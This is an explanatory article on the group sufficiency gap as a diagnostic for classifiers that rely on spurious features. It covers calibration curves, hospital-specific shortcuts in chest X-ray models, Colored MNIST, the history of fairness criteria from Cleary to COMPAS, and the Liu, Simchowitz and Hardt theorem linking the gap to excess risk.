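# The group sufficiency gap as a test of whether a model relies on spurious features

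## Scores, groups and features that mislead

For a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the group sufficiency gap measures how much the outcome rate among cases with the same prediction differs between groups. For example, if the share of patients who are ill among those rated 90% likely to be ill differs between two hospitals, the gap is above zero. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) defined the gap for groups such as race and gender. Researchers who study why models fail in new settings later used it to compare hospitals and other sources of data, because a gap between sources suggests that the model relies on something whose link to the outcome is unstable.

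### Scores and calibration curves

X is the information the model receives about a case, such as an X-ray image. Y is the label, which is 1 if the case is positive (for example, the patient has pneumonia) and 0 if it is negative. The model uses X to compute a score, f(X), between 0 and 1, which its users read as the probability that Y is 1.

A single case cannot show whether a score was right. In an example from Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), two cases both have a score of 0.7. One turns out negative, so the score is off by 0.7, and the other turns out positive, so it is off by 0.3. But if seven out of ten cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, the model is perfectly calibrated on those ten. In general, a model is calibrated if, among cases with score s, the share of positives is s. In the weather example from Pavlovic's *Understanding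 Model Calibration* (2025), it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

A calibration curve checks this across all scores. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to draw one. Exact scores seldom repeat, so the analyst sorts the cases by score into groups, often ten, and plots one dot for each group. The dot's horizontal position is the group's average score, and its height is the share of positives. A perfectly calibrated model has all its dots on the diagonal. The model under-predicts where the curve is above the diagonal and over-predicts where it is below (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025). For example, a dot at 0.3 across and 0.45 up means that 45% of the patients to whom the model gave a risk of about 30% were ill.

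On such a curve, a dot based on few positive cases can land far from the diagonal by chance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, drew curves for images from two makes of X-ray machine. The worse curve came from a make with only 4 positive cases among 10,970 test images, and they warn that the number of positives visibly affects the result. A calibrated model may also be uninformative. If 7 animals in a set of 10 are cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has no calibration error, as Pavlovic points out, but it cannot tell a cat from a dog.

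E[Y] is the average of Y. Since Y is always 0 or 1, this average is the share of positives, known as the base rate. A vertical bar means "among cases with", so E[Y | f(X) = 0.9] is the share of positives among cases with a score of 0.9. The conditional expectation E[Y | f(X)] is that share as it varies with the score, which is the height of the calibration curve. Let A be the group a case belongs to. Then E[Y | f(X), A] is the share of positives among cases with the same score in the same group, which gives a separate calibration curve for each group.

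The curve for everyone together is an average of the group curves, weighted at each score by how many cases each group contributes there. This average can make a model look well calibrated when one group's scores are too high and the other's are too low, because the errors cancel. Lane describes a little-used plot, the grouping diagram, which splits each bin of scores in two to reveal such errors.

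### Core features and spurious features

A group can be any subset of the cases. The literature on unreliable models calls a group an "environment" when its cases were collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. Some papers say "domain" instead, and *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses "environment", "domain" and "group" interchangeably.

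Environments matter because a model can learn features that are specific to a place and unrelated to the disease. Technicians taking a chest X-ray often place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and these tokens differ between hospitals. If one hospital also has far more pneumonia, its style of token becomes a good predictor of pneumonia.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the conditions for this in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a neural network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two. Ranking patients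 by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The token is a spurious feature, meaning one whose link to the label changes between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a spurious correlation as one that held in past data but can't be counted on to hold the same way later. The link is real in the training data, and a model that uses it makes better predictions there. A core feature, such as the shadow that an infection casts on the lung, bears on the label in the way the task intends, and there is reason to expect that it will continue to do so.

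A core feature can be more common in one place than in another. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses lung cancer as an example. Smoking habits and technicians' marks on X-rays both vary between hospitals. Smoking has the same effect on cancer in every hospital, and cancer shows up on the image in the same way, but the link between the marks and the label changes.

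Some features are hard to classify as either spurious or core. A chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, is visible on many X-rays of patients with that condition. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Zech and colleagues note that because drains are common practice, a model like this may do well at new hospitals and still be of limited use. The patients who most need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet. The drain is not spurious under the definition above as long as its link to the label stays stable, but it is hardly a core feature either.

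These problems persist in newer models. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a work on how AI systems reason about medical images, lists markers for portable X-ray machines and the characteristic look of images from a particular scanner or site among the shortcuts that test-makers should look for. However, the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model's internal features may reveal which hospital an image came from without the model using that fact to predict disease. The 99.9% figure shows that the clue was available, but it would take another experiment to find out whether a pneumonia model uses it.

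### Why held-out accuracy does not expose the problem

A model is usually checked by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data set aside before training. These held-out images contain the same tokens as the training images, with the same link to pneumonia, so a model's reliance on the tokens raises its measured accuracy.

Zech and colleagues showed this by changing only where the pneumonia patients came from. They built sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both sources had the same 5% rate, the network scored an AUC of 0.739 on held-out images from the two sources and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% there, 0.1% at the NIH), the held-out AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia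 cases, so the fall from 0.732 is uncertain, but the experiment does establish that a large gain on held-out images from the original two sources brought no gain at the new hospital.

More elaborate versions of the usual test, such as cross-validation, have the same weakness. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. If images from several scanners are pooled, every training round includes images from the same scanners as the test images. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) warns that this overlap can hide errors even though no test label leaks into training.

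In Zech's lopsided data, the spurious feature improves held-out accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a similar case from dermatology, in which a network for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around spots they judged cancerous. Those marks will be missing if the network is supposed to help make the judgment. But the paper is mainly about cases where the core features would be enough. Training can then produce any of several models with equal held-out accuracy, some of which rely on the core features and some on shortcuts. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and these models performed differently on tests of particular behavior that matters in use. Their held-out accuracy was the same, so it can't be used to choose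 among them.

Testing the model at a new hospital would help, but developers often have no labeled data from one. They frequently do have training data from several sources, which they tend to mix. Arjovsky and colleagues object to this because random shuffling makes the training and test sets look alike but discards the record of which case came from which source. That record could show whether a link is stable.

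### The same score in two hospitals

If the developers keep the record, they might find something like the example Wald and colleagues imagine. Among all patients to whom a model gives a score of 0.9, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other.

If each hospital contributes 100 such patients, 180 of the 200 are ill, which is 90%. The combined calibration curve therefore lies exactly on the diagonal at 0.9, and an analyst who looked only at that curve would find nothing wrong. No single score would suit both hospitals, since lowering it to 0.85 for the first would make it less accurate for the second. Something in the images leads the model to give a score of 0.9 in both hospitals, but it is associated with a different risk in each.

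A spurious feature could easily make the same score correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. For example, a model might raise its score whenever an X-ray has the marker for a portable machine, because bedside patients in the pooled data are often ill. One hospital X-rays most of its inpatients at the bedside, while the other does this only for those too sick to move. The marker adds the same amount to the score at both hospitals, but patients with the marker are sicker at the second.

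Wald and colleagues conclude that such a difference is grounds to suspect that the model relies on spurious correlations, and that a match between hospitals may be a sign of robustness. They are right to be cautious, because scores commonly mean different things in different hospitals. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied three models from one children's hospital, each for a different set of patients, to 47 others. The models estimate the risk that a child will be back in hospital within 30 days. Two of them were adequately calibrated at 9 of the 47 hospitals and the third at only 3. The third model underestimated risk across the whole range at one hospital and overestimated it for high-risk children at another.

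These models used a few inputs, such as age, diagnosis and earlier hospital stays, that most doctors would consider reasonable. Their calibration may have varied for more ordinary reasons than reliance on spurious features. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients usually differ notably between hospitals, even when the inclusion criteria are similar. The inputs may also omit a cause of illness that is more common in one hospital than in another.

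### Colored MNIST

With real hospitals nobody knows for certain which features a model ought to use. Researchers therefore like to try their methods on data where they have planted the spurious feature themselves, and the most common example in this literature is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits in shades of gray. They make each image in four steps:

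1. Give the image a provisional label by its shape: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label Y.
3. Copy Y to get a color code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

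Shape is the core feature here and color the spurious one. The flips fix how often each agrees with the final label:

| Environment | Color agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 90% | 75% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% |

The noise in step 2 makes a quarter of the labels wrong on purpose, so that color predicts the label better than shape does throughout training. Without the noise, a model could predict every label from shape and would not need color. A red 3, for example, has a color that points to label 1 and a shape that points to label 0. In the training environments, color is right at odds of 4 to 1 or 9 to 1, and shape at odds of 3 to 1. Because the two clues err independently and the two labels are about equally common, a model that weighs the clues correctly will predict the label that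 color indicates whenever they disagree.

The example is also more controlled than a comparison of any two hospitals, because only the link between color and label changes across the three environments. The mix of digits and the base rate stay the same.

If the two training environments are the same size, a model that uses only color classifies 85% of their held-out images correctly, compared with 75% for a model that uses only shape. Choosing between them by held-out accuracy would therefore favor the color model, and ordinary training does produce a network that classifies mainly by color. In the test environment, the color model's accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape model's stays at 75%.

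## The sufficiency gap and its origin in fairness research

In the 1960s, American psychologists compared groups' outcome rates at the same score to judge whether college and employment tests were biased. Computer scientists returned to this method fifty years later in a dispute over risk scores for criminal defendants.

### From college tests to COMPAS

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), the law led researchers to ask whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses one line to predict all students' later grades from their test scores. The test is biased if these predictions are "consistently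 too high or too low for members of the subgroup". Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of bias against Black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

Like a calibration curve, Cleary's line gives the average outcome at each score. If one line fits both groups, knowing a student's group does not improve the prediction made from the test score. This is close to what researchers now call sufficiency, which means that among cases with the same score, the label does not depend on the group. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the two criteria are equivalent if scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Comparing regression lines became a central way to check tests for bias, although Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Not Seeing Clearly With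 Cleary*, argue that it has many shortcomings.

One objection, raised as early as 1971, is that a test satisfying Cleary's definition will make different kinds of errors in two groups with different base rates. A rival criterion, separation, addresses this by requiring that the score not depend on the group among cases with the same label. Richard Darlington wrote both criteria as correlations and found that they conflict. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between group and outcome and 0.5 between test and outcome. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between group and test, while separation requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two values are equal only if the test predicts perfectly or the group is unrelated to the outcome. Work on such definitions stopped soon after 1976, without agreement on which one to use.

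The conflict resurfaced in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that gives defendants in American courts a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The company that made the tool replied that its scores were calibrated within each racial group. Both claims could be true because ProPublica's concerned separation and the company's concerned calibration.

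### Why calibration and separation conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, and independently Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, soon proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both criteria. According to the summary in *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), a score that is calibrated in both groups can also have equal averages across groups for positives and for negatives only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

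An invented example with two possible scores shows how the conflict arises:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with score 0.8 | 50, of which 40 positive | 40, of which 32 positive |
| Cases with score 0.2 | 50, of which 10 positive | 90, of which 18 positive |
| Base rate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 130 (38%) |
| Negatives with score 0.8 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The score is calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 and 20% of the cases scored 0.2 are positive. Yet a negative case in group 1 is twice as likely to score 0.8 as one in the other group, because group 1 has more cases scored 0.8, a fifth of which are negative, and fewer negative cases overall.

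An imperfect score cannot satisfy both calibration and separation when two groups have different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, u the average score of its positives and v the average score of its negatives. The group's average score is then pu + (1 − p)v. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so p = pu + (1 − p)v, which rearranges to p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. Separation requires u and v to be the same in both groups, and for fixed u and v this equation allows only one value of p. The exception is u = 1 and v = 0, where every positive gets a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

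A score that is sufficient but not calibrated has the same problem. Replacing each score with the outcome rate among the cases that share it calibrates the score and preserves separation if the original score satisfied it.

### Definitions of the gaps

Real scores seldom satisfy any of these criteria exactly, so Liu and colleagues defined gaps that measure how far a score is from each. The sufficiency gap compares the outcome rate at a score in a case's own group with the rate at that score in everyone together:

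suf(A) = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − E[Y | f(X), A]| ]

The outer E averages over all cases, and the outer bars take the absolute value of the difference. In the earlier example, the two hospitals had illness rates of 85% and 95% at a score of 0.9, and their combined rate was 90%, so every patient with that score contributes 0.05 to the average. This is the pooled form of the gap. A pairwise form, which compares the two hospitals directly, would give 0.10.

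The calibration gap replaces the combined outcome rate with the score itself:

cal(A) = E[ |f(X) − E[Y | f(X), A]| ]

A score that is calibrated in every group is also sufficient, because the outcome rate at score s is then s in all of them. The reverse doesn't hold, as these invented numbers show:

| Score | Positives in group 1 | Positives in group 2 | Distance from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
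| 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 60% | 0.3 |

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but in both groups the outcome occurs at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The sufficiency gap is zero because each score corresponds to the same rate in both groups. But all the scores are too high, and if a third of each group has each score, the calibration gap is 0.2. Replacing each score with the actual rate removes the calibration gap and doesn't require knowing anyone's group. No such relabeling can remove a sufficiency gap, because at least one score would need a different new value for each group.

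The gap for a single group, suf(a), is the same average taken over only the cases in group a. The overall gap is the average of these single-group gaps, weighted by group size, so it can be small even when the gap for a small group is large. Suppose 10% of cases belong to a small group whose outcome rate is 10 percentage points above everyone else's at every score, and that both groups have the same mix of scores. The combined rate is then only 1 point above the large group's. The gap is 0.09 for the small group and 0.01 for the large one, so the overall gap is 0.018. If the groups were equal in size, the same 10-point difference would give an overall gap of 0.05.

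Finally, the separation gap compares average scores among cases with the same label:

sep(A) = E[ |E[f(X) | Y, A] − E[f(X) | Y]| ]

In the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, negatives average 0.32 in group 1 and 0.26 in group 2, and positives average 0.68 in group 1 and 0.58 in group 2. The separation gap is about 0.037, while the sufficiency and calibration gaps are both zero.

### From scores to decisions

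Lenders and judges have to turn a score into a yes or a no, usually by choosing a threshold. The resulting decisions can violate sufficiency even if the score is perfectly calibrated in each group. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, where the score is the probability of repaying. In one group the lender accepts 10 people with a score of 0.6 and 20 with a score of 0.9, so 24 of the 30 repay (80%). In another group it accepts 20 people with a score of 0.6 and 10 with a score of 0.9, so only 21 of the 30 repay (70%). The repayment rates differ because the accepted people in each group have a different mix of scores, even though each score means the same in both groups.

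Separation doesn't have this weakness. If people who will repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same share of them in each group scores above any given threshold.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, work out the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires groups to have the same share of positives among those accepted, p, and the same share among those rejected, q. If the decision rule accepts a fraction m of a group, the group's base rate must equal mp + (1 − m)q. For a given m, accepting people from the highest score down gives the highest p and lowest q, with a lottery at the cutoff score if only some of the people with that score can be accepted. Deciding more cases by chance moves both p and q toward the base rate. Each group therefore has a region of achievable pairs (p,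 q), and a sufficient rule must use a pair that lies in both groups' regions.

Their algorithm picks the pair with the lowest loss along the edge of the overlap. That pair is typically inside one group's region rather than on its edge, so a plain threshold can't achieve it, and some decisions about that group have to be random.

Accuracy fell only slightly in their three case studies. With FICO credit scores, the most accurate rule without a fairness constraint was right for 88.2% of people. Among those it accepted, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. Among those it rejected, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. The sufficient rule made these rates the same for both groups, at 91% for accepted people and 23% for rejected people, with an accuracy of 86.8%. On California census data, used to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold, accuracy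 fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. The rates for men and women still differed by less than half a percentage point because the scores were only approximately calibrated.

For COMPAS, the most accurate sufficient rule selected all Black defendants with a score of at least 5, but the matching rule for white defendants required a lottery because no threshold could produce it. Benger and Ligett had no official outcome rates for each score, so they used each score's overall reoffending rate and assumed that the scores were calibrated in both groups. Even if that assumption is right, a court would have to defend using a lottery for white defendants only. With more than two groups, the regions may not overlap at all, and then no sufficient rule can distinguish between people within every group.

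A researcher who wants to know whether a score means the same thing in two hospitals should compare the illness rates of patients with the same score. Illness rates among all patients above a threshold could differ just because the hospitals have different mixes of scores above it.

### The excess-risk theorem

Developers seldom require sufficiency when they train a model, but trained scores often come close to it. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that connects the sufficiency gap to the model's loss. The loss is a penalty on each prediction, which training is meant to reduce. A common choice is squared loss, (f(X) − Y)². The risk L(f) is the average loss over the whole population, including cases not in the training data.

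The theorem compares f with a benchmark that uses the group as well as the features:

b(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

This is the share of positives among cases in group a with features x. The benchmark is calibrated in every group, and therefore sufficient. No score can have a lower risk, and a score that uses only X usually has a higher one. The difference L(f) − L(b) is the excess risk. The theorem states that the sufficiency gap and the calibration gap are both at most

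4 × √( (L(f) − L(b)) / κ )

The constant κ describes how quickly the loss grows as a prediction moves away from the truth. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for logistic loss (measured in bits), which is the usual loss for models that output probabilities. The result applies to any score, however it was produced.

The proof has four steps:

1. For squared loss, the excess risk is exactly the average of (f − b)². For the other losses that the theorem covers, it is at least κ times that average. A score with low excess risk is therefore close to the benchmark for most cases.
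2. Among cases with the same score in the same group, the share of positives equals the average of b.
3. At each score, the calibration error in a group is therefore the average of f − b over those cases. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so the calibration gap can't exceed the average size of f − b, which in turn is at most the square root of the average of (f − b)².
4. For the sufficiency gap, Liu and colleagues compare the group curves and the combined curve of f with those of the benchmark, which has no gap. Adding up the possible errors gives the factor of 4.

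The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Step 3 gives a factor of 1 for the calibration gap, and a shorter version of step 4 does the same for the sufficiency gap. At each score, the combined outcome rate is the average of the group rates, so no other single number, including the score, has a smaller average squared distance from them. Step 3 limits the score's distance from the group rates, so the same limit applies to the combined rate.

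The hospital example shows that the factor can't be lower than 1. Suppose every patient has a score of 0.9, the true risks are 0.85 and 0.95, and the features contain no further information. The excess squared loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, equals the sufficiency gap, while the published bound is 0.20.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the model's loss. With the factor of 1, a sufficiency gap of 0.05 proves that the model's squared loss is at least 0.0025 above the benchmark's. But a small gap does not prove that the loss is low. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated and sufficient, yet it may be nearly useless.

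For a single group a, the published bound is 2 × √( (L(f) − L(b)) / (κ × Pr[A = a]) ), where Pr[A = a] is the group's share of the population. The printed proof supports a factor of 4 for the sufficiency gap, not 2, but the shorter argument also gives a factor of 1 here. The group's share matters more than the factor. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the bound is ten times as large as for the whole population, because a model can be badly wrong about a few people without much effect on its average loss.

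### Where excess risk comes from

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues divide the excess risk into three parts:

- **Limited training:** the difference between the model's risk and the lowest risk that any model of the same type could achieve. More training data reduces it.
- **Limited model type:** the difference between that lowest risk and the risk of E[Y | X], the best possible score based on the features alone. A more flexible type of model reduces it.
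- **Missing group information:** the average variance of b(X, A) across groups among cases with the same features.

Missing group information limits what ordinary training can achieve. In the hospital example, where the features do not distinguish the two sets of patients, this variance is 0.0025, and neither more data nor a larger network will reduce it. The only way to reduce it is to tell the model which hospital the patient is in or to add features that account for the difference.

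This part is zero when the group has no bearing on the label once the features are known. It is also zero when the group does have a bearing but the features reveal the group, so that cases with identical features all come from one group. Chest X-rays are close to the second situation, since the network that Zech and colleagues trained could identify which hospital an image came from almost without error. A flexible enough pneumonia model could then reach a small gap by recognizing the hospital and adjusting its scores.

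Liu and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't involve the loss. The best score based only on the features has a sufficiency gap of at most √(2 log 2 × I), where I is the conditional mutual information between label and group given the features. This is the information the group adds about the label once the features are known, so if it is zero, the gap is zero too.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports experimental results consistent with this analysis. The experiments compared models that received the group as an input with models that did not, on simulated and real tabular data. When the label depended on the group given the features, models without the group were miscalibrated for subgroups and violated sufficiency. Models with the group satisfied sufficiency in every setting. Adding the group also generally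 improved predictions, except when the features already separated the groups or the group made no difference.

### Lower bounds

The square root in the theorem means that the gap can shrink much more slowly than the loss. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem in which this is unavoidable. Each case is a point on a circle, and the probability of a positive label rises from 1/4 at one point to 3/4 at the opposite point. A line through the center divides the circle into two groups. The model has to learn the direction in which the probability rises. If its estimate is off by some angle, cases with the same score on different sides of the line have different true probabilities, and the sufficiency gap is the sine of that angle, divided by 2π.

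With n training cases, ordinary training reaches an excess risk at most proportional to 1/n, but the gap has a fixed chance of being at least proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the excess risk about a hundred times smaller but the gap only about ten times smaller. No other way of choosing a linear score from the same data does substantially better. In a variant where a small group makes up a fraction p of the cases, the gap for that group is proportional to 1/√(pn), so it depends roughly on the number of training cases from that group. In both constructions the features determine the group, so missing group information does not cause the gap.

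For separation the effect of training is the opposite. The separation gap is at least

C × Q − 2 × √( (L(f) − L(b)) / κ )

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the label's variance that remains when both features and group are known, so it is 0 if perfect prediction is possible and 1 if the features and group are useless. In the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, if no better prediction is possible, C is 0.65 and Q is 0.057. Their product is 0.037, which equals the separation gap calculated above. As training reduces the excess risk, the subtracted term shrinks toward zero, leaving a separation gap of at least C × Q. Earlier work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg's group had shown that exact calibration and exact separation are incompatible, and this bound gives the minimum amount by which a nearly calibrated score must violate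 separation.

### Experiments on income and reoffending

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on two datasets. Adult has 14 features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Broward data has 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years. They trained logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, on 80% of each dataset.

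On the Adult dataset, a model with access to all features was close to calibrated by gender and by race. Removing the group from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in each of the ten score ranges. The results were similar for groups based on age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender, although for some of these the intervals did not overlap in every score range. Overlapping intervals are fairly weak evidence of equal rates, especially for small groups, whose intervals are wide.

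The more informative experiments changed the excess risk. Nobody knows the benchmark's risk on real data, so Liu and colleagues varied things that should raise or lower the model's own:

| What they varied on Adult | Logistic loss | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| More training cases | Fell | Fell, and approached zero for race |
| Fewer features | Rose | Rose |
| Stronger limit on the size of the weights | Rose | Rose |

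The separation gap did not shrink with more training cases and stayed well above zero, as the lower bound predicts.

The Broward results were noisier. For race, the sufficiency gap again fell with more training data, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03 throughout. That could come from missing group information or a limit of logistic regression. But the test set had only about 1,400 people, and dividing so few people by score and gender produces some gap by chance.

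These experiments confirm that loss and gap rise and fall together for a simple model on ordinary data. They do not establish how large the gap will be for a given model, because the excess risk is unknown. Both datasets also have thousands of people in most of the relevant groups.

### Many small groups

In *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (2022), however, Shui, Xu and colleagues argued that ordinary training may not keep the gap small when there are hundreds of groups with little data in each, because a large network can fit a group's few training cases without learning how the label behaves in that group. They also gave a version of the bound that does not depend on a loss function, in which the sufficiency gap is at most 4 times the average absolute value of f − b. This average is never larger than the square root of the average square of f − b, so for squared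 loss the bound is at least as tight as the published theorem. If the groups are equally large, the bound becomes 4 times the average over groups of the distance between f and that group's own benchmark.

A single score can be close to all these benchmarks only if the benchmarks are similar. Shui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this. Training alternates between two stages. The first fits a separate model to each group's data, with a penalty for moving away from a shared model, and the second moves the shared model toward the group models. The penalty lets the model for a group with little data use information from the other groups.

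They tested the method on Amazon reviews by 200 users, treating each user as a group of 75 to 400 reviews, and on online comments that mention one of four racial categories. Compared with ordinary training, the gap fell by about 3 percentage points on the reviews, with slightly lower accuracy, and by 3 to 3.5 points on the comments, with nearly the same accuracy. With almost no penalty, the group models overfitted, and both accuracy and the gap got worse. With a very strong penalty, the predictions became almost random, accuracy fell to 55%, and the gap was large again.

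Even the best method left a gap of more than 0.20 on the Amazon reviews. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because each user has only a few test reviews, spread over several score ranges.

### What calibration leaves open about fairness

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is an efficient way to get group calibration when the type of model is flexible enough, there is enough training data, and the features roughly predict the group. They see this as a limitation of calibration as a fairness standard. If ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway, then calibration is a suitable standard only for someone who already expects ordinary training to be fair when it has enough data. It cannot address objections to such training itself, such as its unequal error rates.

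Sufficiency still has practical value. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) argues that it is especially important when the decision maker sees both the score and the person's group. If the same score means different things for different groups, the decision maker will learn to read it differently for each. But the paper also points out that sufficiency does not prevent discrimination, because a score can mix high-risk and low-risk members of a group and give them all an intermediate value. In the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose that a positive label means repaying a loan. A lender could give all 130 people in group 2 a score of 0.38, their base rate. The score would still be calibrated, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would reject all 40 people who have an 80% chance of repaying.

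The choice of label also affects whether a sufficiency test detects bias. Carey and Wu describe an American health tool, applied to roughly 200 million people a year, that used predicted health-care costs to measure how sick patients were. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care tends to cost less than that of equally ill white patients. As Shui and colleagues note, Black patients were at higher risk of severe illness than white patients with the same score. A sufficiency test with cost as the label could miss this entirely, because the problem appears only when the label is illness. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

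## Reading the gap across environments

The groups in the sufficiency gap can be environments as well as demographic groups. If A is the hospital that treated a patient, the formula stays the same, but the reason for wanting a small gap changes. If patients with the same score have different average outcomes in two hospitals, the score may also be wrong in a new hospital.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) spelled out this connection in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, the first version of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. Domain generalization is the study of how to make models work in environments absent from their training data.

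### The environment invariance constraint

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the final prediction from that list. Let Φ(X) be the representation and h one particular value of it. The environment invariance constraint is

E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₂]

for every h and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. If Φ(X) is a single number, the score, then this is sufficiency with the environment as the group.

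Researchers impose the constraint because features that cause the label should continue to predict it when conditions change, while features that are effects of the label may not. They usually can't observe which features are causes, but they can check whether a feature's link to the label is the same in several environments, so Creager and colleagues describe invariance as a proxy for causality. In Colored MNIST, the label is based on the shape and the color is based on the label, so changing how the color is assigned doesn't affect the link between shape and label.

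If the base rate is the same in every environment, a representation that maps every image to the same value satisfies the sufficiency constraint. Methods that impose this constraint therefore also need to reward accurate predictions.

Whether a model passes also depends on which groups the analyst compares. Creager and colleagues imagine a hospital that serves two populations during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first most patients from one population are sick and most from the other are well, so a model that detects which population a patient belongs to is accurate. Later the virus spreads to the other population and the pattern reverses. Comparing the two periods would expose the model's reliance on population, because patients with high scores are mostly sick in the first period and mostly well in the second. Comparing the two populations might not, because the model gives high scores almost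 only to one and low scores almost only to the other, so there are few patients with the same score to compare across populations.

### Fairness criteria and their counterparts

The 2020 paper has a table that pairs methods from the two fields by the quantity they try to equalize or keep low across groups. In plainer words, its main rows are:

| Aim | Groups known? | Distribution shift | Fairness |
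|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every group | Yes | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | Yes | Group distributionally robust optimization | – |
| Lowest loss under the worst reweighting of the cases | No | Distributionally robust optimization | Fairness without demographics |
| Equal outcome rates at each score | Yes | Score-based invariant risk minimization | Group sufficiency |
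| Equal outcome rates at each value of a representation | Yes | Invariant risk minimization | The same method, with demographic groups |
| Equal outcome rates at each value of a representation | No | Environment inference | Environment inference |
| Equal calibration error at each score | No | – | Multicalibration |

A dash means the table lists no method for that combination. The idea of searching for unrecorded groups came from fairness research, where collecting demographic data is often legally or ethically difficult.

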